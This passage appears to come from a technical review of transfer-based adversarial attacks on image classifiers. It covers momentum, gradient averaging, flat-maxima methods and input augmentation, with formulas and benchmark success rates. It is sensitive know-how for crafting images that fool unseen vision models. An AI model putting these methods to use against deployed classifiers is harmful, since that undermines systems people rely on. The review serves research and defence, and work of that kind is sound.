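Dong and colleagues explain the first two rows by analogy with training. FGSM underfits the surrogate because it uses a straight-line approximation over too long a distance. I-FGSM overfits the surrogate, meaning that further optimisation raises the surrogate's loss without raising the target's error. They saw the same pattern with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They used only images that every network had classified correctly, so mistakes on the clean images cannot explain the pattern.

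In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, however, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that the iterative attack usually transferred better than FGSM. For example, from ResNet101 to VGG-16, it succeeded on 40.0% of images, compared with 33.1% for FGSM. FGSM transferred better only when the surrogate was a VGG network and the target was a ResNet or DenseNet.

The step size may explain some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues took five steps of 5 levels with a budget of 15, so a pixel could take one step in the wrong direction and still finish at the limit. With the benchmark's smaller steps, a pixel that takes even one step in the wrong direction finishes below the limit. Some of FGSM's lead in the benchmark may therefore come from changing the image more, rather than from a better direction.

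### Noise in the surrogate's gradient

How much a transferred step harms the target depends on the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Wu and colleagues argue that noise increases this angle. Two accurate networks should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, because both approximate the same true boundaries between classes. But each surface also has its own small bumps, and the gradient at a single point depends on both these bumps and the shared slope.

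Their remedy is to average the gradient over many nearby points:

$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[\nabla J(x+\xi)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla J(x+\xi_i)$$

Here each $\xi_i$ is random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The shared slope is much the same at all these points, so averaging preserves it, while the effects of the bumps partly cancel. If the bumps were independent from point to point, averaging 20 gradients would reduce their effect to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 22%, of their effect on a single gradient.

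Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient for two pairs of networks on 5,000 images. The similarity rose steadily with the number of samples $m$.

They also took one image and split the gradient of a ResNet34 surrogate into the averaged direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small step along either changed ResNet34's prediction. A small step along the averaged direction also changed the prediction of the target, DenseNet121, but even a large step along the remainder did not. So what they call noise is a real weakness of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. This was a single image, but it shows how an attack can succeed completely on one network and waste much of its perturbation budget on another.

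For a fair comparison, two attacks each used 100 gradients per image. One took 100 plain steps, and the other took five steps, averaging 20 gradients in each. Averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% from DenseNet121 to ResNet152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% from VGG-13 to ResNet152. The plain attack probably wasn't weakened by taking so many steps, since a five-step version did slightly worse in another test, from DenseNet121 to VGG-13 (58.7% against 62.2%).

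The best σ for the noise added for averaging was about 15 levels for ResNet18 and 20 for DenseNet161, roughly the size of the whole perturbation budget. If σ is much smaller, all the samples fall on the same bump in the loss surface, and averaging their gradients doesn't smooth it out. If σ is much larger, the average no longer reflects the loss surface near the image.

### Momentum

Momentum averages over time instead of space, and costs no extra gradients. Dong and colleagues keep a running total $g$ and step along its sign:

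$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total starts at zero. In each iteration the attacker computes the gradient at the current image and divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values over all pixels. The attacker then multiplies the old total by the decay factor μ, adds the normalised gradient, and moves each pixel by α in the direction of the total's sign at that pixel.

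Suppose that the normalised gradients for one pixel are +0.6, −0.5, +0.6 and −0.5 in four iterations, with μ = 1 and steps of 1.6 levels. (Real values would be tiny, since the absolute values over 150,528 pixel values must add up to one, but only their relative sizes matter here.)

| Iteration | Gradient | I-FGSM step | Running total | MI step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 0.6 | +1.6 |
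| 2 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 | +1.6 |
| 3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 0.7 | +1.6 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0.2 | +1.6 |

I-FGSM returns the pixel to its starting value because the sign function ignores the larger size of the positive gradients. MI's running total takes size into account, so MI moves the pixel 6.4 levels in one direction. With μ = 0.5, the totals would be 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.25, and the steps would cancel as they do in I-FGSM.

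The normalisation matters because gradients change size during an attack. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. Its magnitude is 0.01 when the network is 99% confident in the true class and 0.9 when confidence has fallen to 10%. Without normalisation, gradients from late iterations could outweigh the early ones ninety to one, and the early ones would contribute very little to the total.

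Setting μ to 0 gives I-FGSM, and setting it to 1 gives all past gradients equal weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at around 1. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MI raised success on Inception-v4 from I-FGSM's 22.8% to 48.8% and still fooled the surrogate every time. Its transfer also held up as iterations increased from one to ten, while I-FGSM's fell.

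"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" found a higher cosine similarity between successive perturbations with the momentum iterative method (MI) than without momentum, so MI's updates are steadier. The paper suggests that this helps the image escape small regions that only the surrogate misclassifies. It also suggests that steadier steps move pixels further, giving the final perturbation a larger L2 norm, which may itself improve transfer.

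The experiments cannot separate the two effects. A repeat of the comparison with an L2 budget attacked six networks together and tested on a seventh, Inception-v3. Momentum raised the success rate from 65.3% to 89.7%. However, under an L2 budget too, ten steps in changing directions end up closer to the start than ten steps in a steady direction, so this comparison cannot separate the effects either.

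Wu and colleagues provide a somewhat better check, because their larger steps let a pixel recover from a reversal. Momentum still added 9 to 16 points in all six pairings of ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG-13, though they drew the images for the two attacks separately. Perturbation size is therefore probably not the whole explanation. A direct test would rescale both perturbations to the same L2 norm before trying them on the target.

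### Looking ahead

MI computes the gradient at the current image, even though the running total will probably carry the image onward in a direction that is already fairly predictable. The Nesterov variant, NI, computes it further along that direction:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t + \alpha\mu g_t,\, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_t + \alpha\mu g_t,\, y)\|_1}$$

If the loss starts to fall a short distance ahead, the gradient there points back, and the running total of gradients begins to turn before the image overshoots. The idea comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard way to speed up optimisation.

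PI looks ahead along the most recent gradient instead of the running total. The pixel in the table shows the difference. Before the third iteration its running total is +0.1 and its last gradient −0.5, so NI would test a slightly higher value and PI a lower one. NI therefore follows the long-term trend, and PI responds to the latest change. (Wang and colleagues use the initials PI for an unrelated patch-wise method.)

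In their benchmark, NI raises the success rate on VGG-16 from MI's 57.9% to 66.5%, but on the vision transformer only from 14.5% to 15.4%. NI looks ahead but still computes the gradient at a single point, so that gradient can be as noisy as the one at the image itself.

How far NI looks ahead also depends on how the code normalises the gradient, so two programs that both seem to follow the formula can run quite different attacks. If the code divides by the L1 norm, as in the formula, the absolute values in $g$ add up to at most nine after nine iterations, spread over 150,528 pixel values. The look-ahead is then about 0.0001 levels on average, which is practically zero. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead leaves every step of MI unchanged, but makes the look-ahead in NI comparable to a full step.

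### Averaging over neighbours

Momentum and averaging over nearby points work well together. Wu and colleagues tested both on attacks transferred from ResNet18 to DenseNet121. Momentum alone had a success rate of 65.6%, averaging alone 73.1%, and the two combined 86.5%. The comparison favours averaging, which used 100 gradients per image while momentum used five, but the combination beat both methods for every pair of models they tried.

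Variance tuning (VT) is a widely used combination of this kind. It samples $N$ random points around the image and calculates how their average gradient differs from the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x'_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x'_t + r_i) - \nabla J(x'_t)$$

The attacker adds $V$ to the gradient before normalising it and adding it to the running total. Despite its name, $V$ is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. Wang and colleagues write the update with $V$ calculated at the current image, so the gradient at that image cancels out and the update becomes MI with an averaged gradient.

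*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu et al., 2023) describes VT as using the correction from the previous iteration, in which case the gradient terms do not cancel exactly. If a pixel's last gradient was −0.5 and its neighbours averaged +0.1, VT adds 0.6 to the next gradient, on the assumption that the local error has not changed much. VT usually uses 20 neighbours, each within 24 levels (1.5 times the budget) of the current image in every pixel value.

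Some authors class VT as input augmentation instead of gradient stabilisation. This is reasonable, since adding random noise to an image is a transformation, like resizing or shifting it, and VT averages gradients over the transformed copies. The argument for calling it stabilisation is that noise at this scale only samples the loss surface near the image, and the aim is a steadier update. The classification doesn't affect the computation, but it can change the result of a comparison between the two families.

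Enhanced momentum extends the idea behind PI. The attacker samples several points (Ge and colleagues use 11) on a line through the image, along the previous averaged gradient, and averages the gradients there. In the benchmark, this beats VT on VGG-16 (84.7% against 70.8%) but does worse on the vision transformer (25.2% against 31.9%). Perhaps a line that follows the surrogate's gradients misses directions that matter for a very different architecture, while VT's random neighbours spread over all directions.

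The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also averages gradients over random neighbours of the image and uses the average to correct the gradient at the image itself. It then adds a penalty for pixels whose gradient changes sign between iterations. MI uses past gradients to decide which way to change such a pixel, whereas GRA's penalty assumes that a sign change means the direction is unreliable. GRA's success rate reaches 46.3% on the vision transformer, though its rate on the surrogate drops to 97.5%.

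### Searching for flat maxima

Another group of methods searches for a flat maximum, a point of high loss whose surroundings also have high loss. The idea is that the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but does not line up with it perfectly, so a flat maximum is more likely than a sharp peak to still have high loss on the target.

A surrogate's loss surface might have two peaks along a single direction. At distance $d$ from the top, the loss is $5 - d^2$ on the first peak and $4 - 0.1d^2$ on the second. An ordinary attack tends to end at the first peak because it is higher. If the target has the same surface shifted by 2 along that direction, an image at the top of the surrogate's first peak has a loss of only 1 on the target, while an image at the top of the second has a loss of 3.6.

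Gradient averaging already favours the second peak. For noise with standard deviation σ, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(x+\xi)] \approx J(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature over all pixel directions. At a maximum the trace is negative, so sharper peaks lose more. With σ = 1.5, the averaged loss is 2.75 at the top of the first peak and about 3.8 at the top of the second. Wu and colleagues' averaging and the search for flat maxima are therefore closely related, even though one began as a cure for noise and the other as a theory of good end points.

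Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) pursues flatness through the worst case:

$$\max_{x'}\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x' + n, y)$$

In each iteration, the attacker first searches around the current image for the change $n$ that lowers the surrogate's loss most, then computes the gradient at the changed image and uses it to move the current image. A sharp peak in the loss scores badly in this search even if its top is high, because the loss is much lower close by.

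RAP's inner search takes a lot of computation. Ge and colleagues ran RAP for 400 iterations, with a ten-step inner search in each iteration after the first 100. This required roughly 3,400 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for MI.

The method that Ge and colleagues propose, PGN (penalising gradient norm), avoids the inner search. A surface with small gradients throughout a neighbourhood must be nearly level there, so they subtract the size of the gradient from the loss:

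$$\max_{x'}\; \Big[J(x', y) - \lambda \max_{z \in \mathcal{B}_\zeta(x')} \|\nabla J(z,y)\|_2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_\zeta(x')$ is the neighbourhood of the image with radius ζ. Finding its largest gradient is impractical, so PGN samples random points $z$ from it and evaluates both terms there. To climb this objective the attacker needs the gradient of the gradient's norm, which is $H \nabla J / \|\nabla J\|_2$. For a 224 × 224 image the Hessian has about 23 billion entries, but PGN needs only its product with one vector. If $v = -\nabla J(z)/\|\nabla J(z)\|_2$ is the downhill direction, two ordinary gradients give that product approximately:

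$$H v \approx \frac{\nabla J(z + \alpha v) - \nabla J(z)}{\alpha}$$

Since the penalty contributes $+\lambda H v$ to the update, substituting this and writing $\delta = \lambda/\alpha$ gives

$$\nabla J(z) + \lambda H v \approx (1-\delta)\,\nabla J(z) + \delta\,\nabla J(z + \alpha v)$$

PGN computes the gradient at a neighbour, takes a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again and takes a weighted average of the two. Equal weights worked best in the paper's tests. PGN does this for 20 neighbours, whose pixel values each differ from the current image's by at most 48 levels (three times the budget), and passes the average of the 20 results to the momentum rule.

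The approximation keeps most of the exact penalty's benefit. When Ge and colleagues added the exact penalty to I-FGSM, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 27.8% to 39.2%, and with the approximation it rose to 37.9%. The approximation took 96 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 470 seconds for the exact calculation, and used about a fifth of the memory.

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, combine the worst case with the average. A later version of the paper calls the method MEF, for maximin expected flatness. They sample 20 neighbours, move each a little towards lower loss, and then maximise

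$$\mathbb{E}[J] - \lambda\,\sigma(J)$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are taken over the moved neighbours. To find the direction of lower loss without extra computation, they reuse gradients from earlier iterations. The simplest version moves each neighbour against the sign of the last gradient. They obtained better transfer by using the difference between the last two gradients, and that is the version they recommend.

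Qiu and colleagues also prove that RAP and PGN are limiting cases of this objective. With a single neighbour there is no spread, and if the search region around it is as large as the whole neighbourhood, only RAP's worst-case problem remains. For PGN, the reason is that the loss in a very small neighbourhood is nearly a straight slope. If each pixel value varies uniformly within ±ξ, then

$$\sigma(J) \approx \frac{\xi}{\sqrt{3}}\,\|\nabla J\|_2$$

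so penalising the spread is the same as penalising the gradient's size. This equivalence needs a small neighbourhood, whereas PGN in practice samples up to 48 levels away, where a straight line is unlikely to describe the surface.

The number of gradients needed for each image differs greatly between the methods. The counts below follow from the settings of the two papers.

| Method | Gradients per image |
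|---|---|
| I-FGSM, MI, NI | 10 |
| Enhanced momentum, 11 points | 110 |
| MEF, 20 neighbours | 200 |
| VT, 20 neighbours and the image itself | 210 |
| PGN, 20 neighbours, two gradients each | 400 |
| RAP, 400 iterations | about 3,400 |

### Does flatness itself cause transfer?

Ge and colleagues present the link between flatness and transfer as an assumption. They base it on an analogy with training, where networks whose weights lie in a flat minimum of the training loss often do better on new data. The altered image corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the new data. They acknowledge that they have no theory connecting flatness to transfer, as do Qiu and colleagues.

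A partial argument is available from the same second-order expansion as before. Let $p$ be the target's own nearest maximum and $A$ the steepness with which its loss curves downwards there. Then

$$J_{\text{target}}(x') \approx J_{\text{target}}(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x'-p)^{\top} A\,(x'-p)$$

The altered image loses less of its effect if the surface is flatter or if $x'$ is closer to $p$. The loss of effect is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance, so halving the curvature halves it, while halving the distance reduces it to a quarter. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* looks for points that are both flat and close to a local optimum of every surrogate.

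The argument's weak point is that $A$ belongs to the target, while the attacker can flatten only the surrogate's surface. Flatness on the surrogate helps if the two networks curve in similar ways, or if it steers the attack away from features that only the surrogate has. The mathematics guarantees neither, so an image in the middle of a wide plateau on the surrogate could still be far from any high point on the target.

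Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, suggest why flatness might carry over to other models. They analyse an attack that moves sampled neighbours towards the points where it works least well, much as RAP does, and show that it implicitly reduces both the trace of the Hessian and the size of the gradient. They argue that a smaller trace makes the altered image more probable under the distribution of natural images. They rely on the experiments of Ge and colleagues for the claim that a smoother surface improves transfer.

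Those experiments mostly show that attacks designed to find flat maxima transfer well. But PGN also averages over a wide neighbourhood, which Wu and colleagues had already found to help without any penalty. Comparing PGN with the same attack without the penalty helps separate the two effects. Ge and colleagues did this by setting δ to 0, which leaves plain averaging over the same 20 neighbours, and found that transfer rose as they increased δ to 0.5. The penalty doubles the number of gradients, but 20 neighbours is already a fairly large sample, so the extra gradients alone probably do not explain the gain.

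*Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of how much the penalty adds. It uses ResNet50 as the surrogate and allows every sampling method five neighbours. Its figures, averaged over the eight other networks, are 56.8% for MI, 73.5% for VT, 78.1% for GRA and 79.6% for PGN. VT therefore achieves most of the improvement over MI by averaging over neighbours, without an explicit flatness term.

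Tao and colleagues argue that earlier methods flatten only the lowest-loss point near the image and leave sharp drops on the way to it. Their attack measures the loss at five points along a straight downhill path and tries to raise it at all of them. Its success rate is 80.9%, 1.3 points higher than PGN's. However, it uses 30 gradients per iteration where PGN uses ten, and their own tests show that success keeps rising with more neighbours up to about 25. The extra gradients could explain such a small gain, so it is weak evidence for their claim that uneven paths are the primary cause of poor transfer.

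Two other papers from 2025 also find existing measures of flatness inadequate, though both still hold that flatter is better. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) objects that RAP and PGN use only first-order information, and adds curvature to the attack's objective. The objection has some force, because the gradient is zero at the top of both sharp and flat peaks. PGN partly avoids this problem by measuring gradients at neighbouring points, where the sides of a sharp peak are steep. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) warns that a region can seem flat when it is not, and combines first- and second-order information to guard against this.

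MEF's settings are harder to reconcile with that belief. Qiu and colleagues set λ, the weight on the spread of the loss, to the step size divided by the number of iterations. With their step of 1.6/255 and ten iterations, λ is about 0.0006, so the objective is almost entirely the average loss. Larger values reduced transfer. The shift towards lower loss must also be small. It is set to 0.15 times the budget, and success fell sharply from 0.2 times onwards. MEF still transfers better than PGN in the benchmark, with 68.4% against 50.1% on the vision transformer. Its success seems to come more from where it samples gradients than from any explicit penalty on unevenness.

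RAP should be a good test because it optimises for flatness most directly, but its published results conflict. Ge and colleagues report success rates of 84.5% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 and 56.9% to an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Qiu and colleagues report 74.2% and 16.3% for the same pairs. Their results for PGN agree to within half a point, so the discrepancy is specific to RAP. The two teams used different step sizes, which may be the reason. RAP beats enhanced momentum on both targets in Ge and colleagues' results but loses on both in Qiu and colleagues'.

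The flatness explanation can also be tested without a second network. If the loss stays high all around an altered image, small changes to its pixels should not undo the attack. Wu and colleagues found that images made with averaged gradients survived noise, blur, rotation and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones. The results for PGN are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how many attacks still worked after various disturbances, and PGN did better than plain MI in six of twelve combinations of network and disturbance. After JPEG compression, it did worse than MI on all three networks they tested, with 41.7% of attacks still working on VGG-19 against 62.5% for MI. Either PGN's maxima are less flat than the theory requires, or flatness against random neighbours does not protect against the structured changes that compression makes.

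Other improvements do not target flatness. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) changes how the attack turns its running total into a perturbation, and raises the success of MI, NI, VT, enhanced momentum, PGN and the first version of MEF. If flat end points were all that mattered, a different scaling of the update should help methods that already search for them only if it leads to flatter ones.

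Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, explain MI and VT with an older theory that transfer depends on similar gradients and a smooth loss surface. They point out that researchers have tested most theories of transfer with large budgets and undefended targets, so a theory that fits those results may not hold for stronger networks. A more direct test of flatness is still missing. Researchers could take many altered images with the same surrogate loss and L2 norm, measure the flatness around each on the surrogate and on the target, and check which of the two measurements predicts the target's errors.

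## How does input augmentation help an attack transfer?

Gradient stabilisation mostly collects gradients from points close to the altered image, whereas input augmentation collects them from versions of the image that show the same object but can differ greatly in pixel values. Shifting a photograph of a dog sideways by five pixels changes many of its values by much more than 16 levels, but a person still sees the same dog, and a good network usually assigns the same label.

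The attacker picks a family of random transformations $T$, such as small shifts, and maximises the average loss over all of them instead of the loss at one image:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[J(T(x'), y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so in each iteration the attacker draws $m$ transformations at random and averages their gradients:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'} J(T_i(x'), y)$$

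The backward pass runs through the surrogate and then through the transformation, so every gradient is taken with respect to the pixels of the untransformed adversarial image $x'$. This only works if the transformation is differentiable. The average of these gradients then replaces the ordinary gradient in I-FGSM or MI. The perturbation budget applies to $x'$, not to the transformed copies, and the target receives $x'$ untransformed.

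Suppose one perturbation raises the surrogate's loss to 6 on the image itself but only to 0.5 on two shifted copies, while another raises it to 3 on all three. An ordinary attack would select the first, but an augmented attack would select the second because its average loss over the three versions is 3, compared with about 2.3 for the first. At a loss of 0.5, the surrogate still gives the true class a probability of 61%, so a shift of a few pixels would undo the first perturbation.

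Even one transformed copy of the image per iteration can be enough. Its gradient is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all the transformations, but each iteration draws a new transformation, and momentum averages the gradients over the iterations.

A useful transformation has to leave the network's answer roughly unchanged but still change the gradient. If a transformation left the loss exactly the same for every possible image, then $J(T(x)) = J(x)$ everywhere, and differentiating both sides would give the same gradient with and without the transformation, so the extra copies would add nothing.

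### The comparison with training

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, build on the analogy with training in which the altered image stands for the weights, the surrogate for the training data and the targets for the test data. More data is a standard cure for overfitting, and here more data means more networks. Training extra networks is expensive, so Lin and colleagues make them out of the one they have. If a transformation barely changes the loss, they treat the surrogate with that transformation in front of it as a new network:

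$$f'(x) = f(T(x))$$

They call this model augmentation. Averaging gradients over five transformations is then the same as attacking five related networks at once.

The comparison between training a classifier and optimising an attack is a useful source of ideas, but it is loose in several places. ImageNet training uses more than a million photographs, whereas the attack uses one network and some variations on it that all share the same weights. Training and test photographs usually come from the same source, so success on one is evidence about the other. Networks are not drawn at random from a shared population in this way, and a vision transformer differs from a ResNet50 by much more than a slight enlargement of the input. People flip photographs during training because new photographs will contain dogs facing both ways. There is no similar reason to expect that resizing the input imitates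 a change of architecture.

The analogy also leads to wrong predictions. Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, improves generalisation in ordinary training. But *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that using it in an attack from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 raised the success rate only from 43.6% to 44.2%.

### Resizing, shifting, dimming and mixing

**DI** was the first input-augmentation attack. Earlier work on defences had found that randomly resizing and padding an altered image can make it harmless. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) put the same operations inside the attack so that it would find perturbations that survive them.

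For a network that takes 299 × 299 images, DI enlarges the picture to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels and then adds a border of zeros to bring it to 330 × 330. The border can fall more on one side than the other, so the picture also moves. Counting every size and position, there are 11,439 possible versions. DI uses a transformed version only some of the time:

$$T(x; p) = \begin{cases} T(x) & \text{with probability } p \\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

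Xie and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 and used one copy per iteration. They tested on 5,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and let each attack change a pixel value by at most 15 levels, in about 19 steps of one level. When they attacked Inception-v4 with images made on Inception-v3, I-FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images, DI on 35.5%, MI on 36.6%, and DI with momentum on 63.9%. All four attacks fooled the surrogate 99.9% of the time. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding transferred best.

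Input augmentation can improve transfer while reducing success on the attacked networks. In an attack on six networks together, with Inception-v3 held out as the target, adding DI to I-FGSM raised success on the target from 43.7% to 69.9% but lowered it on the attacked networks from 96.6% to 88.9%. Higher values of $p$ strengthened both effects. At $p = 1$, the attack computes gradients only on transformed images, although it submits the untransformed one.

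**TI** averages over shifts. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted to fool defended networks, which seemed to rely on different regions of the image from standard ones. They maximise a weighted sum of losses, where $T_{ij}$ moves the image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other:

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x'), y)$$

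With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction there are 225 versions, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. Dong and colleagues get by with one. The exact gradient of the sum is

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla J\big|_{T_{ij}(x')}\Big)$$

In words, the attacker shifts the image, computes the gradient there, and shifts the gradient back so that each number lines up with its own pixel. They then assume that the gradient at the shifted image is about the same as the gradient at the original. Under that assumption, the sum consists of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is a convolution with a kernel $W$ made of the weights:

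$$W * \nabla J(x', y)$$

A convolution replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If three pixels in a row have gradients +4, −1 and +4, a kernel of ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the middle value to 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the middle pixel moves up with its neighbours instead of down. This makes the perturbations visibly smoother. Kernels that give less weight to larger shifts worked better than a uniform one.

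The assumption about gradients is the weak step. Dong and colleagues support it by showing that the average loss hardly changes when the image moves by up to ten pixels. But if shifts did not change the loss at all, the gradient would move with the object, and shifting it back would recover the original gradient. The average over all 225 versions would then equal the original gradient, with no blur. The kernel is therefore better understood as a way to smooth the gradient than as a shortcut for averaging over shifts.

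This may help explain why TI's results vary so much. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the kernel with momentum, and TI fools VGG-16 on 57.9% of all images, the same as momentum alone. Zhao and colleagues instead used five randomly shifted copies, and TI was among the best augmentation methods they tested.

**SI** leaves the geometry alone and divides the pixel values. Lin and colleagues average the gradient over five copies:

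$$\bar g = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_{x'} J\!\left(\frac{x'}{2^i}, y\right)$$

A pixel value of 200 becomes 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in the dimmed copies. The stated justification is that the average loss of four networks on 1,000 images, measured at scales from 0.1 to 2, was nearly constant between 0.1 and 1.3. The faintest copy has a scale of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the tested range. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding the scaled copies to the NI attack raised its success rate on Inception-v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%.

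Lin and colleagues do not know why networks tolerate dimming, but they suggest that the reason may be batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. This explanation is incomplete because at test time batch normalisation usually applies averages stored during training, which do not adjust to a darker image.

**Admix** adds a faint second photograph before scaling:

$$\tilde x = \gamma_i \,(x' + \eta\, x''), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{1}{2^i}, \quad \eta = 0.2$$

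Here $x''$ is a random image from another class. The attacker keeps the original label, so a picture of a dog with a trace of a teapot is still labelled a dog. With η = 0.2, a pixel of 150 combined with one of 100 becomes 170 before scaling. With η = 0, Admix is the same as SI. Admix uses three added images and five scales, which makes 15 copies per iteration.

The *Admix* paper compares all four methods, each combined with momentum, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The percentages are out of all 1,000 altered images.

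| Method | Copies per iteration | Inception-v4 | ResNet101 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI only | 1 | 43.6% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| DI | 1 | 64.3% | 53.2% | 19.9% |
| TI (kernel) | 1 | 48.8% | 39.5% | 24.8% |
| SI | 5 | 69.4% | 62.7% | 32.5% |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6% | 75.2% | 39.0% |

Every method improves on momentum alone, but the table is not a fair comparison of the transformations themselves, because Admix computes 15 gradients for each one DI computes. TI does worse than DI on the two standard targets and better on the adversarially trained one, which fits its original purpose.

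### Later designs

Resizing, shifting and dimming all transform the image as a whole, which can be done in only a limited number of ways. Most later methods use transformations that change the gradient more.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* that pixel transformations do not produce networks that differ enough from one another. Their method, usually called SSM, converts the image into a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine texture. It randomly changes the strengths of these patterns, using Gaussian noise, and converts the result back into an image. Changing one pattern alters the whole picture a little, so the copy might have slightly coarser texture everywhere while every object stays in place. In the ResNet50 benchmark, SSM fools the vision transformer on 50.7% of images, compared with 27.5% for DI.

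Two methods, SIA and BSR, cut the image into blocks. SIA applies a separate random transformation to each block, so it might dim one corner and shift another. Ten possible operations and nine blocks already give a billion combinations. BSR shuffles the blocks and rotates them. Networks rely on different parts of an object, and BSR is designed to make the attack depend less on the parts that matter to the surrogate. Rearranging the blocks destroys the object's overall shape but keeps most of its texture and small parts. Both methods fool VGG-16 on more than 94% of images in the benchmark.

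DeCoWA warps the image elastically, with a constraint on how far the warping can go. This changes the distances between neighbouring parts of the object by different amounts, unlike a shift or a resize. DeCoWA's images fool VGG-16 98.7% of the time but the ResNet50 surrogate only 92.6%. An attack that optimises mainly for warped copies may lose some success on the unwarped image, much as DI does at high values of $p$.

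An attacker can also choose among existing transformations instead of inventing another. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, first tried five operations on five images, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and nine other networks as targets. In a one-step attack on a picture of a dog, shuffling worked best. With two steps, cropping and then scaling fooled six of the nine targets, and shuffling was no longer the best on average. The test used very few images, and the average gap between shuffling and cropping was only 0.2 networks, but it illustrates how hard the choice is, since picking one of five operations in each of ten iterations gives almost ten million sequences.

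Their method, L2T, learns the choice during the attack. Each operation $o$ has a probability $p_o$. In each iteration L2T:

1. draws several transformations, each a chain of operations, according to these probabilities;
2. averages the gradients of the transformed images and updates the altered image;
3. raises the probabilities of the operations in proportion to the surrogate's loss on the images they produced.

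If each chain has a single operation, and rotation gives a loss of 5 while scaling gives 2, rotation's probability increases two and a half times as much as scaling's. A transformation can also raise the loss by hiding the object, and the update rule increases its probability just as it would for a successful attack. L2T therefore depends on a pool of operations that do little to hide the object. An older method, ATTA, does nearly the opposite and trains a network to find the transformation that best removes the perturbation. In the benchmark, L2T fools VGG-16 on 95.1% of images, while ATTA fools it on 59.7%, barely more than momentum alone does.

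In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) searched for a good combination of augmentations before the attack. They took 46 operations used to train networks, added Admix and the usual chain of DI, SI and TI, and ran a genetic search, which repeatedly keeps the best combinations, crosses them and makes random changes. The best combination contained 33 operations and made 165 copies of the image per iteration, though a random 30 of these copies gave roughly the same transfer. In a smaller search over all 128 combinations of seven methods, adding a method nearly always helped or did no harm. The exceptions were sharpening and repainting the image in the style of a Picasso self-portrait.

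The search scored combinations by their success against the same ImageNet networks used in the main results, so those results probably overstate how well the winning combination works. CIFAR-10 is a better test because the search didn't use it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.02, the combination succeeded against a defended ensemble 46.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the best earlier attack.

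OPS combines random operators with random perturbations of the altered image. Written as an expected loss, it is roughly

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{T,\,r}\big[J(T(x' + r), y)\big]$$

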